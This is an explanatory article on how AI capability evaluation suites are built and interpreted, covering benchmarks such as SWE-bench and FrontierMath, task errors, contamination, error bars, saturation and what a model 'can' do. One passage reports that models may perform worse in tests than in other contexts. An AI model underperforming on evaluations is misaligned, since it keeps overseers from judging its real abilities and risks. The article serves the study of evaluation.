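# Evaluation Suites for AI Capabilities, and What Tests of Current Systems Say About AGI

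## From a test score to a claim about AGI

Capability evaluations test what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. A tester gives the system a set of tasks, scores the results and reports a number, such as the share of software faults the system repaired. Companies and governments use these numbers to decide how much caution a system requires. Many people also use them to make predictions about more advanced systems, up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across the full range of cognitive work. Definitions of AGI differ over which people and which work count. Predicting more advanced systems from a score requires several further assumptions, any one of which can be wrong even if the others are right.

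### Models, benchmarks and harnesses

An AI model is a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or writing text. Most current models learned to do this from data. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, applies the term to a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines the frontier by capability and sets no fixed threshold for model size or training computation, so the boundary changes as the technology advances.

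An evaluation suite is a collection of tasks with fixed instructions, tools, limits and scoring rules. In Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a task has defined inputs and success criteria, a trial is one attempt at it, and a grader is the logic that scores the attempt. A benchmark is a published suite on which researchers compare many systems. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, a system has to fix reported faults in popular Python projects. Its solution passes only if the failing tests now pass and the tests that passed before still do. Other measures combine several benchmarks, such as the Intelligence Index in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which covers nine, grouped into knowledge work, coding, science and general questions. PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led this index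 in November 2026 with 65 points, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

Benchmarks began in the late 1980s as a way for the US defence research agency DARPA to judge whether the AI research it funded was making progress, after years of large promises and disappointed expectations. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes the method DARPA adopted: concrete problems, public training data, and a score on data the models had not seen. This shifted attention from grand claims about general intelligence to narrow ones that outsiders could check. Anyone who now cites a benchmark score as evidence about AGI is moving from a narrow claim back to a grand one.

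A harness is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. As Anthropic points out, a test of an AI agent (a system that takes actions over many steps) therefore measures the model and the harness together. Changing the harness can change the score a lot. Constantin reported in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) that ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, scored OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% using its own harness and at 99.9% using OpenAI's.

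Evaluators also have to distinguish capability from propensity. A capability is what a system can do when the tester brings out its best performance, and a propensity is what the system tends to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, who hold that a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". On this account, a refusal does not prove inability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system that assigns staff to tasks. It may be able to find the most productive assignment but keep producing worse ones because of a bias about age or gender.

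Scores often mix capability with propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment that included question sets in which half the questions have no answer in the accompanying passage. In that experiment, it helped to know how readily a model answers without the necessary information. A model that reads well can still score low on such a set because it guesses readily. Some testers therefore assess capability and propensity separately. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes capability tests of a coding model's knowledge of virology and a propensity test of its honesty.

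### The argument in four premises

The argument from test results to AGI runs as follows:

1. The score reflects the ability.
2. The tested tasks stand for the work of interest.
3. The pattern found in current systems holds for later ones.
4. The tested abilities together cover what AGI requires.

Therefore the test results predict something about AGI.

Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general structure of such reasoning as *M(F) ∧ A → I*, meaning that a measurement *M* of a set of models *F* supports an inference *I* only together with assumptions *A*. The most modest inference is about how the models would perform on more tasks of the same kind. It is justified if the test data are independent of the models, the tasks are drawn at random from one population, and there are enough tasks for the average score to be stable. Claims about abilities, work or AGI require further assumptions.

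Suppose a suite contains 100 software bugs, and three successive models fix 20, 40 and 60 of them. Someone concludes that the next models will fix nearly everything and that AGI is therefore near.

The score may not reflect the model's ability. If the training data contained the published repairs for 30 of the faults, the model could reproduce those from memory. In that case, it repaired only 30 of the 70 faults that were new to it, or 43%. Mistakes in the suite can also lower the score. Anthropic describes how a task in Terminal-Bench, another software benchmark, could ask for a script without saying where to save it, even though the tests checked one particular location. If ten tasks in the suite were defective in this way, the model would have repaired 60 of the 90 workable ones, or 67%.

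A score can be accurate even when the tasks don't represent real work. A software suite supplies a clear description of each bug and a test of whether the fix works. A working engineer may instead receive a vague complaint, ask colleagues what the customer wanted, and decide that another problem should come first. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rated the messiness of its own software tasks on a 16-point scale. The average was 3.2 and no task exceeded 8, whereas writing a good research paper would rate at least 9, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. The choice of tasks can also change scores widely among software benchmarks. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a newer benchmark on which leading models scored about 23% at its release, when comparable models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified.

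Results on longer tasks in realistic settings can be much lower still. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis announced GDPx, a suite that covers 11 fields from chip design to law and allows 8 hours per task. Tamindir reported in *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* that the best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of the tasks. SemiAnalysis believes that safety filters lowered the results of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so part of this gap may not reflect the agents' ability to do the work.

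Even if the score is accurate and the tasks are realistic, the rise from 20 to 40 to 60 describes only three existing models. If the rise came from extra training on fault repair, it may stop when suitable training material runs out. If later models work differently, it may speed up. Patterns across models have shifted before. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, reports Krakauer's analysis of results on four benchmarks. A single common factor accounted for 92% of the variation in scores in 2023–2024, but only 64% after models that reason at length before answering arrived. Krakauer calls the analysis preliminary, and four benchmarks are too few to establish a second factor, but the size of the shift is a reason not to treat such patterns as fixed.

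Lastly, a later model could repair every software fault and still lack much else that AGI requires. Computers reached superhuman level at chess in the late 1990s, but AI took another 20 years to reach human level at Go, as Hernández-Orallo notes in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*. His list of 14 cognitive abilities includes navigation, emotional self-control and the modelling of other people's intentions, which software tasks barely test. Adding subjects to the suite only partly solves this problem. Reynolds observes that success in law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning fits the hypothesis of a general capability, but it also fits narrower hypotheses in which success depends on familiar formats, short tasks or overlap with the training data. All these hypotheses predict the same results on the suite and differ only on tasks outside it, so more tasks of the same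 kind may not tell them apart.

Separate support for each premise is not enough either, because evidence can warrant two inferences individually without warranting the chain that joins them. Reynolds calls this the non-composition principle. In the software example, one study might show that scores predict the quality of repairs in real projects for 2025 models, and another might show that scores rise by 20 points per generation. Even together, they would not show that the quality of real repairs will keep rising, because the connection between score and quality may weaken in later models. Reynolds also cites vendors of legal research tools, who advertised their products as free of hallucinations (invented content) because of how they had built them. A later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. Researchers can still extend a chain by testing each join, but the conclusion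 extends only as far as they have tested.

### Four kinds of claim

People draw four kinds of claim from capability tests, and they need different premises.

| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| A system can do X | The score reflects the ability. If X is work outside the test, the tasks must also stand for that work. |
| A system cannot do X | The same, together with evidence that the testers brought out the system's best performance. |
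| Systems will do X by a certain date | An accurate score, representative tasks, and a pattern that holds for later systems. |
| A system is close to AGI | An accurate score, representative tasks, and abilities that together cover what AGI requires. If "close" refers to time, the pattern must hold for later systems too. |

A single well-documented success can show that a system can do a task. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the job of developing a simple iPhone application and publishing it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it lost track of where certain credentials were. That one run shows the job is feasible for such an agent, but not how often it would succeed. If a system succeeds in 75% of attempts, it has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least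 once in three attempts, but only about a 42% chance of succeeding all three times. A claim that a system "can" do a task should therefore include the success rate and the number of attempts.

Claims that a system cannot do something are harder to support, because a failure has many possible causes. Kapoor and colleagues mention agents that fail because they meet a CAPTCHA or a limit on the number of requests. Anthropic advises that when a frontier model fails a task in every one of many trials, the task is usually defective. Bengio, Clare and colleagues note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that models may also perform worse in tests than in other contexts, as researchers have observed in experiments. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that current tests were in general not sufficient to rule out a harmful capability. According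 to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), established methods still cannot provide high-confidence assurances about worst-case risks. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons.

A 2025 METR study brought wide attention to claims about dates. It tracked the 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's researchers wrote that, if their results carried over to real software work, AI systems would automate many software tasks that take a person a month within five years. Many readers took this as a forecast of AGI in five years. Second Thoughts objects that this reading drops METR's condition about real work and assumes that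 abilities outside software and reasoning improve at the same speed.

Whether a system is close to AGI depends heavily on the definition. Bauschard (2026) recounts in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era" at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, although the company did not officially declare that it had built AGI. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, using a definition that covers most intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer but expressly excludes physical work, dealing with other people and most actual jobs. *Why machines will still not rule the world* takes the opposite side, arguing that doubts about the validity of benchmarks undercut the evidence for general capabilities. Such doubts weaken the inference from a high score to a general ability, but they do not show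 that the ability is absent, which would need separate evidence.

### Who relies on these claims

Developers of frontier models rely most on claims that a model cannot do something. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists three safety frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that define capability thresholds for stronger security and deployment controls. A developer that keeps a model under the lighter controls in effect claims that the model cannot do what the threshold describes. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025.

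Governments have partly avoided the difficulty by basing rules on training computation, which is easier to measure than capability. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (elementary calculations), and US Executive Order 14110 set reporting thresholds at 10<sup>26</sup>. Training computation has become a weaker proxy for capability because developers can now improve results by letting a model compute for longer while it answers, which training thresholds do not count.

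Forecasters need claims about dates. Industry leaders, safety organisations and policy analysts have widely cited METR's time-horizon chart as evidence of rapid growth. Kapoor and colleagues observe that decisions on funding, regulation and safety investment are increasingly based on measurements like this one.

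## How a capability evaluation suite is built

A tester cannot observe reasoning or programming ability directly, only whether a model gets particular tasks right. A high score is evidence of an ability only if success on the tasks depends on that ability. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. The term comes from psychology, where researchers needed a way to judge tests of traits, such as personality, that they could not observe directly.

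*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) divides a benchmark into the phenomenon it is meant to measure, the task used to test it, and the metric that scores the answers. In GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics questions, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer exactly matches the correct one. A mistake in any of these can make the score a poor measure of reasoning, and most of the work of building a suite goes into preventing such mistakes.

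### Defining the ability and choosing the tasks

Builders first define the ability they want to test, including what falls outside it and whether it has parts. Without a definition, people can interpret the same score in different ways. GSM8K's problems draw on reading comprehension, logical reasoning and arithmetic, so a model that misreads a question loses the same point as one that reads it correctly but reasons badly. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring such parts separately. They also suggest that when people disagree about what a word like "reasoning" means, builders at least state something it excludes, such as repeating a memorised answer.

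Next, the builders list the kinds of task that use the ability, so that the suite does not leave out important ones. If a programming suite contains only bug repairs, a high score is evidence that an AI system can repair bugs, but not that it can design new software or review a colleague's code.

The builders then sample tasks from this range. The sample may differ from the whole range in a way that affects the score. Many builders use whatever material is at hand, such as old exam papers, a practice researchers call convenience sampling. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so results on it would not predict how well a model performs with larger numbers. Random sampling avoids this problem, provided the builders can list the tasks to sample from.

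Experts often pick the tasks in an evaluation suite. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, presents a suite of mathematical problems that were still unsolved in August 2026. Bloom chose 68 problems for their mathematical interest and difficulty from the 652 open problems on a website devoted to the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. A random selection would probably have contained easier problems and produced a higher score, so the score doesn't estimate the share of all 652 problems that the model could solve.

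### Instructions, tools and limits

A suite needs fixed instructions, tools and limits because a model can fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred original problems that mathematicians wrote for the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model may reason at length and run Python code for up to 30 seconds per run. It can use at most 1,000,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) and must submit an answer once it reaches 660,000. The instructions also list the available software libraries and warn that the Python tool does not keep variables from one run to the next. Without that warning, the score would partly measure how quickly a model works out how the tool behaves.

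A token budget that is large enough for one generation of models can be too small for the next. In November 2025, Epoch AI increased the token budget tenfold because models were running out of tokens increasingly often, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. It then reran a selection of recent models with the new budget.

Technical failures can lower a score too. When Epoch tested xAI's model Grok 4 on 48 problems in July 2025, network errors and timeouts affected 8 of them. Epoch scored those attempts anyway, which generally meant counting them as wrong. Grok 4 solved only one of the 48 problems (2%), so the 8 interrupted attempts could have changed its score considerably.

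Strict answer formats create a similar problem, because a model may work out the right answer but lose the point for writing it in the wrong form. Bean and colleagues advise builders to test formatting separately or to allow another try.

### Scoring answers and comparing with people

The scoring method has to accept correct work and reject incorrect work. Exact answers are the easiest to check. In FrontierMath, the model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, and it receives one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise. This scoring doesn't check whether the model's reasoning was sound. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's report, says that models had solved only three problems when Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest level of FrontierMath, and that those solutions relied on correct assumptions the models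 had not properly justified. Jay Pantone, a mathematician who wrote one of the problems, said that AI systems used to look for numerical shortcuts.

A formal proof removes this uncertainty. In FrontierMath Erdős, a system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean can only check what someone has expressed in it, so the method suits mathematics better than most other work. Software suites usually run automated tests on the model's code. The model can solve the problem in any way that passes the tests, but the result is only as reliable as the tests.

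Many tasks, such as writing a legal memo, have no single correct result. For these, builders write a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each, or ask a judge to rate the whole answer. Expert judges are expensive and may apply different standards. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes a test for which graders met at Harvard for two days to review proofs by AI. They accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and easy to repair, as journals do, but some answers were borderline, which left the final scores slightly uncertain. An AI judge costs less but can have its own biases, so builders need to compare its judgments with human ones.

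Human baselines, which are people's results on the same tasks, help to interpret a model's score. If skilled people also fail a task, the task may be unclear or impossible, and a model's failure on it does not show a lack of ability. If nearly everyone succeeds, a high score is less impressive than it looks. Baselines become expensive when each task takes an expert many hours.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

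To find out how often builders follow such practices, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and an AI model, GPT-4o mini, reduced them further to 522. Twenty-nine experts then read these papers and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. They answered a fixed set of questions about each benchmark's definition, tasks, metric and claims.

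Almost every paper had a weakness in at least one area. About 22% did not define what they measured, and the reviewers judged 48% of the definitions in the other papers to be contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 28.5% used only artificial ones, such as questions about invented conversations. Convenience sampling was the only method in 12.3% and random sampling the only method in 7.0%. About 43% reused material from earlier benchmarks, and 32% compared models with people. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Just 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

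The review ends with eight recommendations:

| Recommendation | What it asks of the builders |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | State what the benchmark measures and what it leaves out, and measure any parts separately. |
| Measure only the phenomenon | Control for side skills, such as following a strict answer format. |
| Construct a representative dataset | Sample from the whole range of tasks and check the quality of each one. |
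| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Explain what changed and compare results on the old and new versions. |
| Prepare for contamination | Test whether models have seen the tasks, and hold some tasks back. |
| Use statistical methods | Report the number of tasks and the uncertainty of each score. |
| Analyse errors | Find out whether models fail for lack of the ability or for some other reason. |
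| Justify construct validity | Explain why these tasks and this metric are evidence of the ability. |

The percentages are approximate, because the reviewers often disagreed. On 46 papers that reviewers coded twice, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including some that developers now rely on heavily. The reviewers read papers about benchmarks but did not work through the tasks themselves, so their figures do not show how many tasks contain mistakes.

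### Checking tasks for errors

A task is faulty if correct work fails it or incorrect work passes it. OpenAI has published detailed checks of two software benchmarks. It made SWE-bench Verified, the set of Python bug reports described in the previous section, by cleaning up an older benchmark. In 2024 it had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from that benchmark, and kept 500.

Many faults remained. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

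- In 35.5%, the tests required a particular detail that the description didn't mention. The tests for one task called a function by the name `get_annotation`, so a correct repair failed if it used any other name.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered extra functions. One original repair had fixed three separate problems. The task described only one of them, but the tests checked all three.
- The remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

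OpenAI selected 138 tasks that a strong model had trouble with, and the 59.4% error rate applies only to those. It corresponds to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. The error rate of the other 362 tasks is unknown.

Faulty tasks matter much more when scores are high than when they are low. Suppose 10 of 100 tasks reject every correct solution. A model that solves 20% of the sound tasks scores 18 instead of 20, a small difference. A model that solves 90% of the sound tasks scores 81, and one that solves 99% scores 89. The better model fails sound tasks a tenth as often, but its overall failure rate is 11%, compared with 19% for the other model, so most of the improvement doesn't show in the score.

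SWE-bench Verified had reached this stage by February 2026. A model that solved every task except the 82 faulty ones would score 83.6%, and the best published score was 80.9%. A score far above 83.6% would be suspect, because the model would have to pass many tests that correct repairs usually fail. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended the newer SWE-bench Pro.

OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation as well. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each one by running the tests and inspecting the code, and a researcher made the final judgement. This process classed 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a parallel review, five software engineers examined each flagged task and found 249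 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

Some of these faults raise scores. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution could pass. The AI-assisted review put this share at 4.1%. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed only the sound ones would score at most 72.6%, so at least 7.7% of the tasks must be broken ones that the best model passed. By the engineers' count of broken tasks, the figure is at least 14.4%. Those passes may come from weak tests, lucky guesses about missing requirements or earlier exposure to the solution, none of which is good evidence of programming ability.

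Problems written from scratch by specialists can also contain many errors. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Mathematicians then checked the flagged problems by hand. On 12 June Epoch released a second version that corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the set. In Tier 4 it corrected 12 of 50 problems and removed 7. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board, while the ranking of models stayed similar. The errors had therefore made models look weaker than they were.

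Correcting a benchmark can change how models rank. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes an AI tool that checked tasks from 168 benchmarks and found critical issues in more than a quarter of them. Removing the problematic tasks raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and by 9.6% on the software benchmark Terminal-Bench 2, and changed the order of some models. An AI auditor can raise false alarms, so these figures are less certain than those that engineers or mathematicians confirmed.

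*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) sets out an order for such checks. The auditor reads the task, verifies the reference solution, compares the scoring program with the instructions, looks for missing or contradictory requirements, and checks that the software environment works. Finally, the auditor merges findings that a single repair would resolve. Running real solutions through the scoring program also helps. A tolerance that seems reasonable may be too strict when a correct answer arrives in a different order. On one benchmark, this step raised the share of known faults that Claude Opus 4.6 detected from 83% to 92%, though results on another were mixed.

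### Private tasks and contamination

Contamination is the presence of test tasks or their answers in a model's training data. A contaminated score partly measures memory. The risk is high for SWE-bench Verified, because its tasks come from public software projects that many AI developers use for training.

OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks it had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which was not specified in the task description. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included this parameter and the approximate software version that introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording for some tasks. Given only the number of one task, Gemini 3 Flash produced the details of the fix, including the correct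 lines of the file.

These examples prove that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much this raised the overall scores. OpenAI found that models were more likely to succeed on tasks they had seen, but it did not publish a corrected score.

Builders can guard against contamination by keeping tasks private. Epoch has published only 12 of the 338 problems in the corrected FrontierMath and normally reports scores on the others. But OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, had 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions before the correction. Epoch withheld the other 20. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not. On the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the problems OpenAI could see and 42% of those it could not. Epoch considered neither difference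 statistically significant. The comparison therefore gives no clear sign of contamination, though with so few problems it could easily miss a modest effect.

Testing models on new tasks is another way to check for contamination. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software weaknesses into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% on the original benchmark and 39% on a version that OpenAI built from weaknesses of the previous three months. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and 5.5%. Contamination may explain part of these drops, but the newer weaknesses may also be harder to exploit. A fair comparison would need old and new tasks of equal difficulty, which is hard to establish without a model or person who has seen neither.

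Tasks also become less novel with use. Once someone publishes the solution to an open mathematical problem, for example, later models may learn it in training. Builders can add a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps developers find test material and remove it from their training data, but this works only if developers search for the string.

### How uncertain a score is

Even a suite of sound, private tasks gives only an estimate, because a different selection of tasks would have produced a different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a suite as a random sample from a much larger set of possible tasks. The quantity of interest is the average score that the model would get on the larger set. If each task is simply right or wrong and the tasks are independent, the standard error of a score *s* on *n* tasks is

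√(*s*(1 − *s*) / *n*)

The standard error measures how far the score typically lies from the true average. For a model that solves 60% of 50 tasks, it is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) = 0.069, or about 7 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which gives 60% plus or minus about 14 points. If testers repeated the procedure many times with new samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true average. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many tasks, and with 500 tasks the interval shrinks to plus or minus about 4 points.

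Related tasks widen the interval because they provide less independent information. Suppose the 50 tasks form ten groups of five, and a model always solves all or none of the tasks in a group. The suite then has only ten independent results, so the standard error rises to about 15 points and the interval to plus or minus 30. Real groups are rarely so uniform, but the effect can still be large. Miller found that allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. On a test that asks the same mathematics questions in several languages, the standard error nearly doubled. Tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from just 12 software projects, so they may not be fully independent either.

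Chance also affects scores because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs in which GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of 48 problems each time, but 8 different problems in total. *evalci* (2026) warns that one model's score can change between two runs by more than the published gap between two models. Testers can reduce this noise by asking each question several times and averaging the results. In one of Miller's examples, four answers per question halve the variance (the square of the standard error), but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining third comes from the selection of questions.

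Published error bars, where they exist, are often too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing, who found that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small. The correct values would then be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. Even a correct interval accounts only for random error, not for faulty tasks, contamination or a sample that leaves out important work.

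Comparing two models requires a different calculation. Suppose model A solves 30 of the 50 tasks and model B solves 37, a difference of 14 percentage points. If a tester treats the two scores as unrelated, the 95% interval for the difference is plus or minus 18 points, so the models could be equally good. But both models attempted the same tasks, and much of the uncertainty in each score comes from how hard those tasks happened to be. A paired analysis removes this shared uncertainty by using the difference between the two models' results on each task.

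If B solved everything that A solved and 7 more tasks, the interval for the difference narrows to plus or minus 10 points, and B's lead is unlikely to be due to chance. If A solved 8 tasks that B failed and B solved 15 that A failed, the averages are the same but the interval is plus or minus 19 points. These cases look identical in a table of average scores, so testers need to publish or share the result for each task. Miller recommends paired comparisons wherever two models have answered the same questions, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others.

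### Saturation and the course of FrontierMath Tier 4

A test is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the differences between the top models are small enough to be due to chance and their scores are close to the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. They call it stagnated if the top models score alike at a low level, because it may still separate better models later. A benchmark on which models have reached human level is not necessarily saturated, since two models can both outperform people and still differ clearly in score.

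Akhtar and colleagues found saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks, with higher rates among older ones. Benchmarks assembled by experts took longer to saturate. Keeping tasks private made little difference, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks did so, which is too few to draw a conclusion. The count of 29 depends on how the method treats large benchmarks. The researchers measure saturation by dividing the gap between the top and fifth-ranked models by its standard error, but they calculate that error as if a benchmark of 400 tasks had only 20. This makes gaps look less certain and benchmarks look more saturated. When they used the full number of tasks, the order of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18% stayed in the same one of five saturation levels.

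Epoch designed FrontierMath to stay difficult for AI models for a long time. When it launched in November 2024, leading models solved less than 2% of its problems. As models improved, Epoch added a set of problems called Tier 4 in mid-2025. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of these by doing several weeks of research and condensing the result into a question with a checkable answer. Epoch wrote at the time that AI might not solve some of them for decades.

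The best score in July 2025 was about 5%. GPT-5 Pro then reached 13% and Gemini 3 Pro 19%. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reported that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of 48 problems, or 31%, and GPT-5.4 Pro later scored 38%. On the corrected set of June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 88%. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% and solved the one problem no AI system had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

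The step from 38% to 88% overstates the progress between those two models, because Epoch corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems in the meantime. The later rise from 88% to 97.6% took place on a single version of the test, but it amounts to only four problems. Two of that version's 43 problems are public, and the scores cover the other 41, so each problem is worth 2.4 points and 97.6% means 40 were solved. OpenAI gives 87.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 量子位 gives 90.2%, a difference of one problem.

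With so few problems, Tier 4 can barely separate the leading models. In OpenAI's table, Astra's closest rivals score 87.8%, or 36 problems. Even if Astra solved all 36 and four more, two equally good models would produce a result at least that one-sided about one time in eight. Claude Opus 5, at 73.2%, solved ten fewer problems than Astra, a gap much harder to attribute to chance. Tier 4 can therefore still show that a model is well behind the best, but not how much better than Astra a future model is.

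Solving a saturated test is still evidence of ability if the test was valid. Pantone found that the model's solution to the last problem closely resembled his own, which is evidence that the model didn't just find a shortcut. However, the people who wrote these problems already knew the answers. On FrontierMath Erdős, where nobody knew the answers, the same model solved 2 of 68 problems with a budget of $300 per problem.

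## What a model can do and what it shows on a test

GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 Erdős problems. It might have solved more with a larger budget, more attempts or better instructions, and if so, its score understates what it can do. A score can also overstate what a model can do, for instance if the model passes a test without doing the task. Judging how far a score is from a model's capability requires a definition of what a model "can" do.

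### A definition and three hard cases

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model can do X when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". Philosophers call this a conditional analysis because it defines an ability by what would happen under a certain condition. Harding and Sharadin put "tried" in quotation marks because they assume that current models are not agents. For a tester, the condition is roughly met when the instructions and settings direct the model at the task and nothing, such as training to refuse, gets in the way.

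Harding and Sharadin's main example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. One correct verdict could be luck, so he has to judge a range of vases. If he fails in a badly lit room, he may still have the skill. These two points suggest a simpler definition, which they think most practitioners use: a model can do X if it reliably does X under some set of conditions.

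The simpler definition allows success by coincidence. Kevin may have memorised which of these particular vases are forgeries, or he may be picking out the damaged ones, which happen to be the forgeries. A language model can also succeed by coincidence. If a user tells it to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34, it gives the right answer without doing the addition. We can exclude this case by asking what would happen if the model tried to add, and we can detect memorised answers by testing on new examples.

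The definition also depends on what counts as the model. Harding and Sharadin define a model as its architecture and parameters, the numbers set during training. They treat prompts, sampling settings and tools as conditions of the test, like the lighting in Kevin's room. But if every evaluation used the same piece of software, they would count it as part of the model.

Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. On this analysis it cannot solve the problem, because it doesn't succeed reliably. But if a computer can check the answers, as Lean does for proofs, a tester can run the model 3,000 times and keep any answer that passes. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999<sup>3000</sup>, or about 95%, so the model can solve the problem when combined with a checker and 3,000 attempts. Without a checker, nobody could pick out the right answer from thousands of wrong ones. How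 reliable a model has to be also depends on the task. Harding and Sharadin note that for harmful outputs such as hate speech, even one success may be a concern.

Some models succeed at a task only after further training. Training changes the parameters, so strictly speaking the result is a different model, but the original may already have had the ability. If a model refuses to answer questions about virology, and brief training that contains no virology stops the refusals, any knowledge of virology it then shows must have been there before. If the training consisted of thousands of solved virology problems, it could have taught the skill. Judging what the original model could do therefore depends on what the training contained. This distinction may not matter for judging risk. If anyone can download a model and train it cheaply, testers need to know what it could do after that training.

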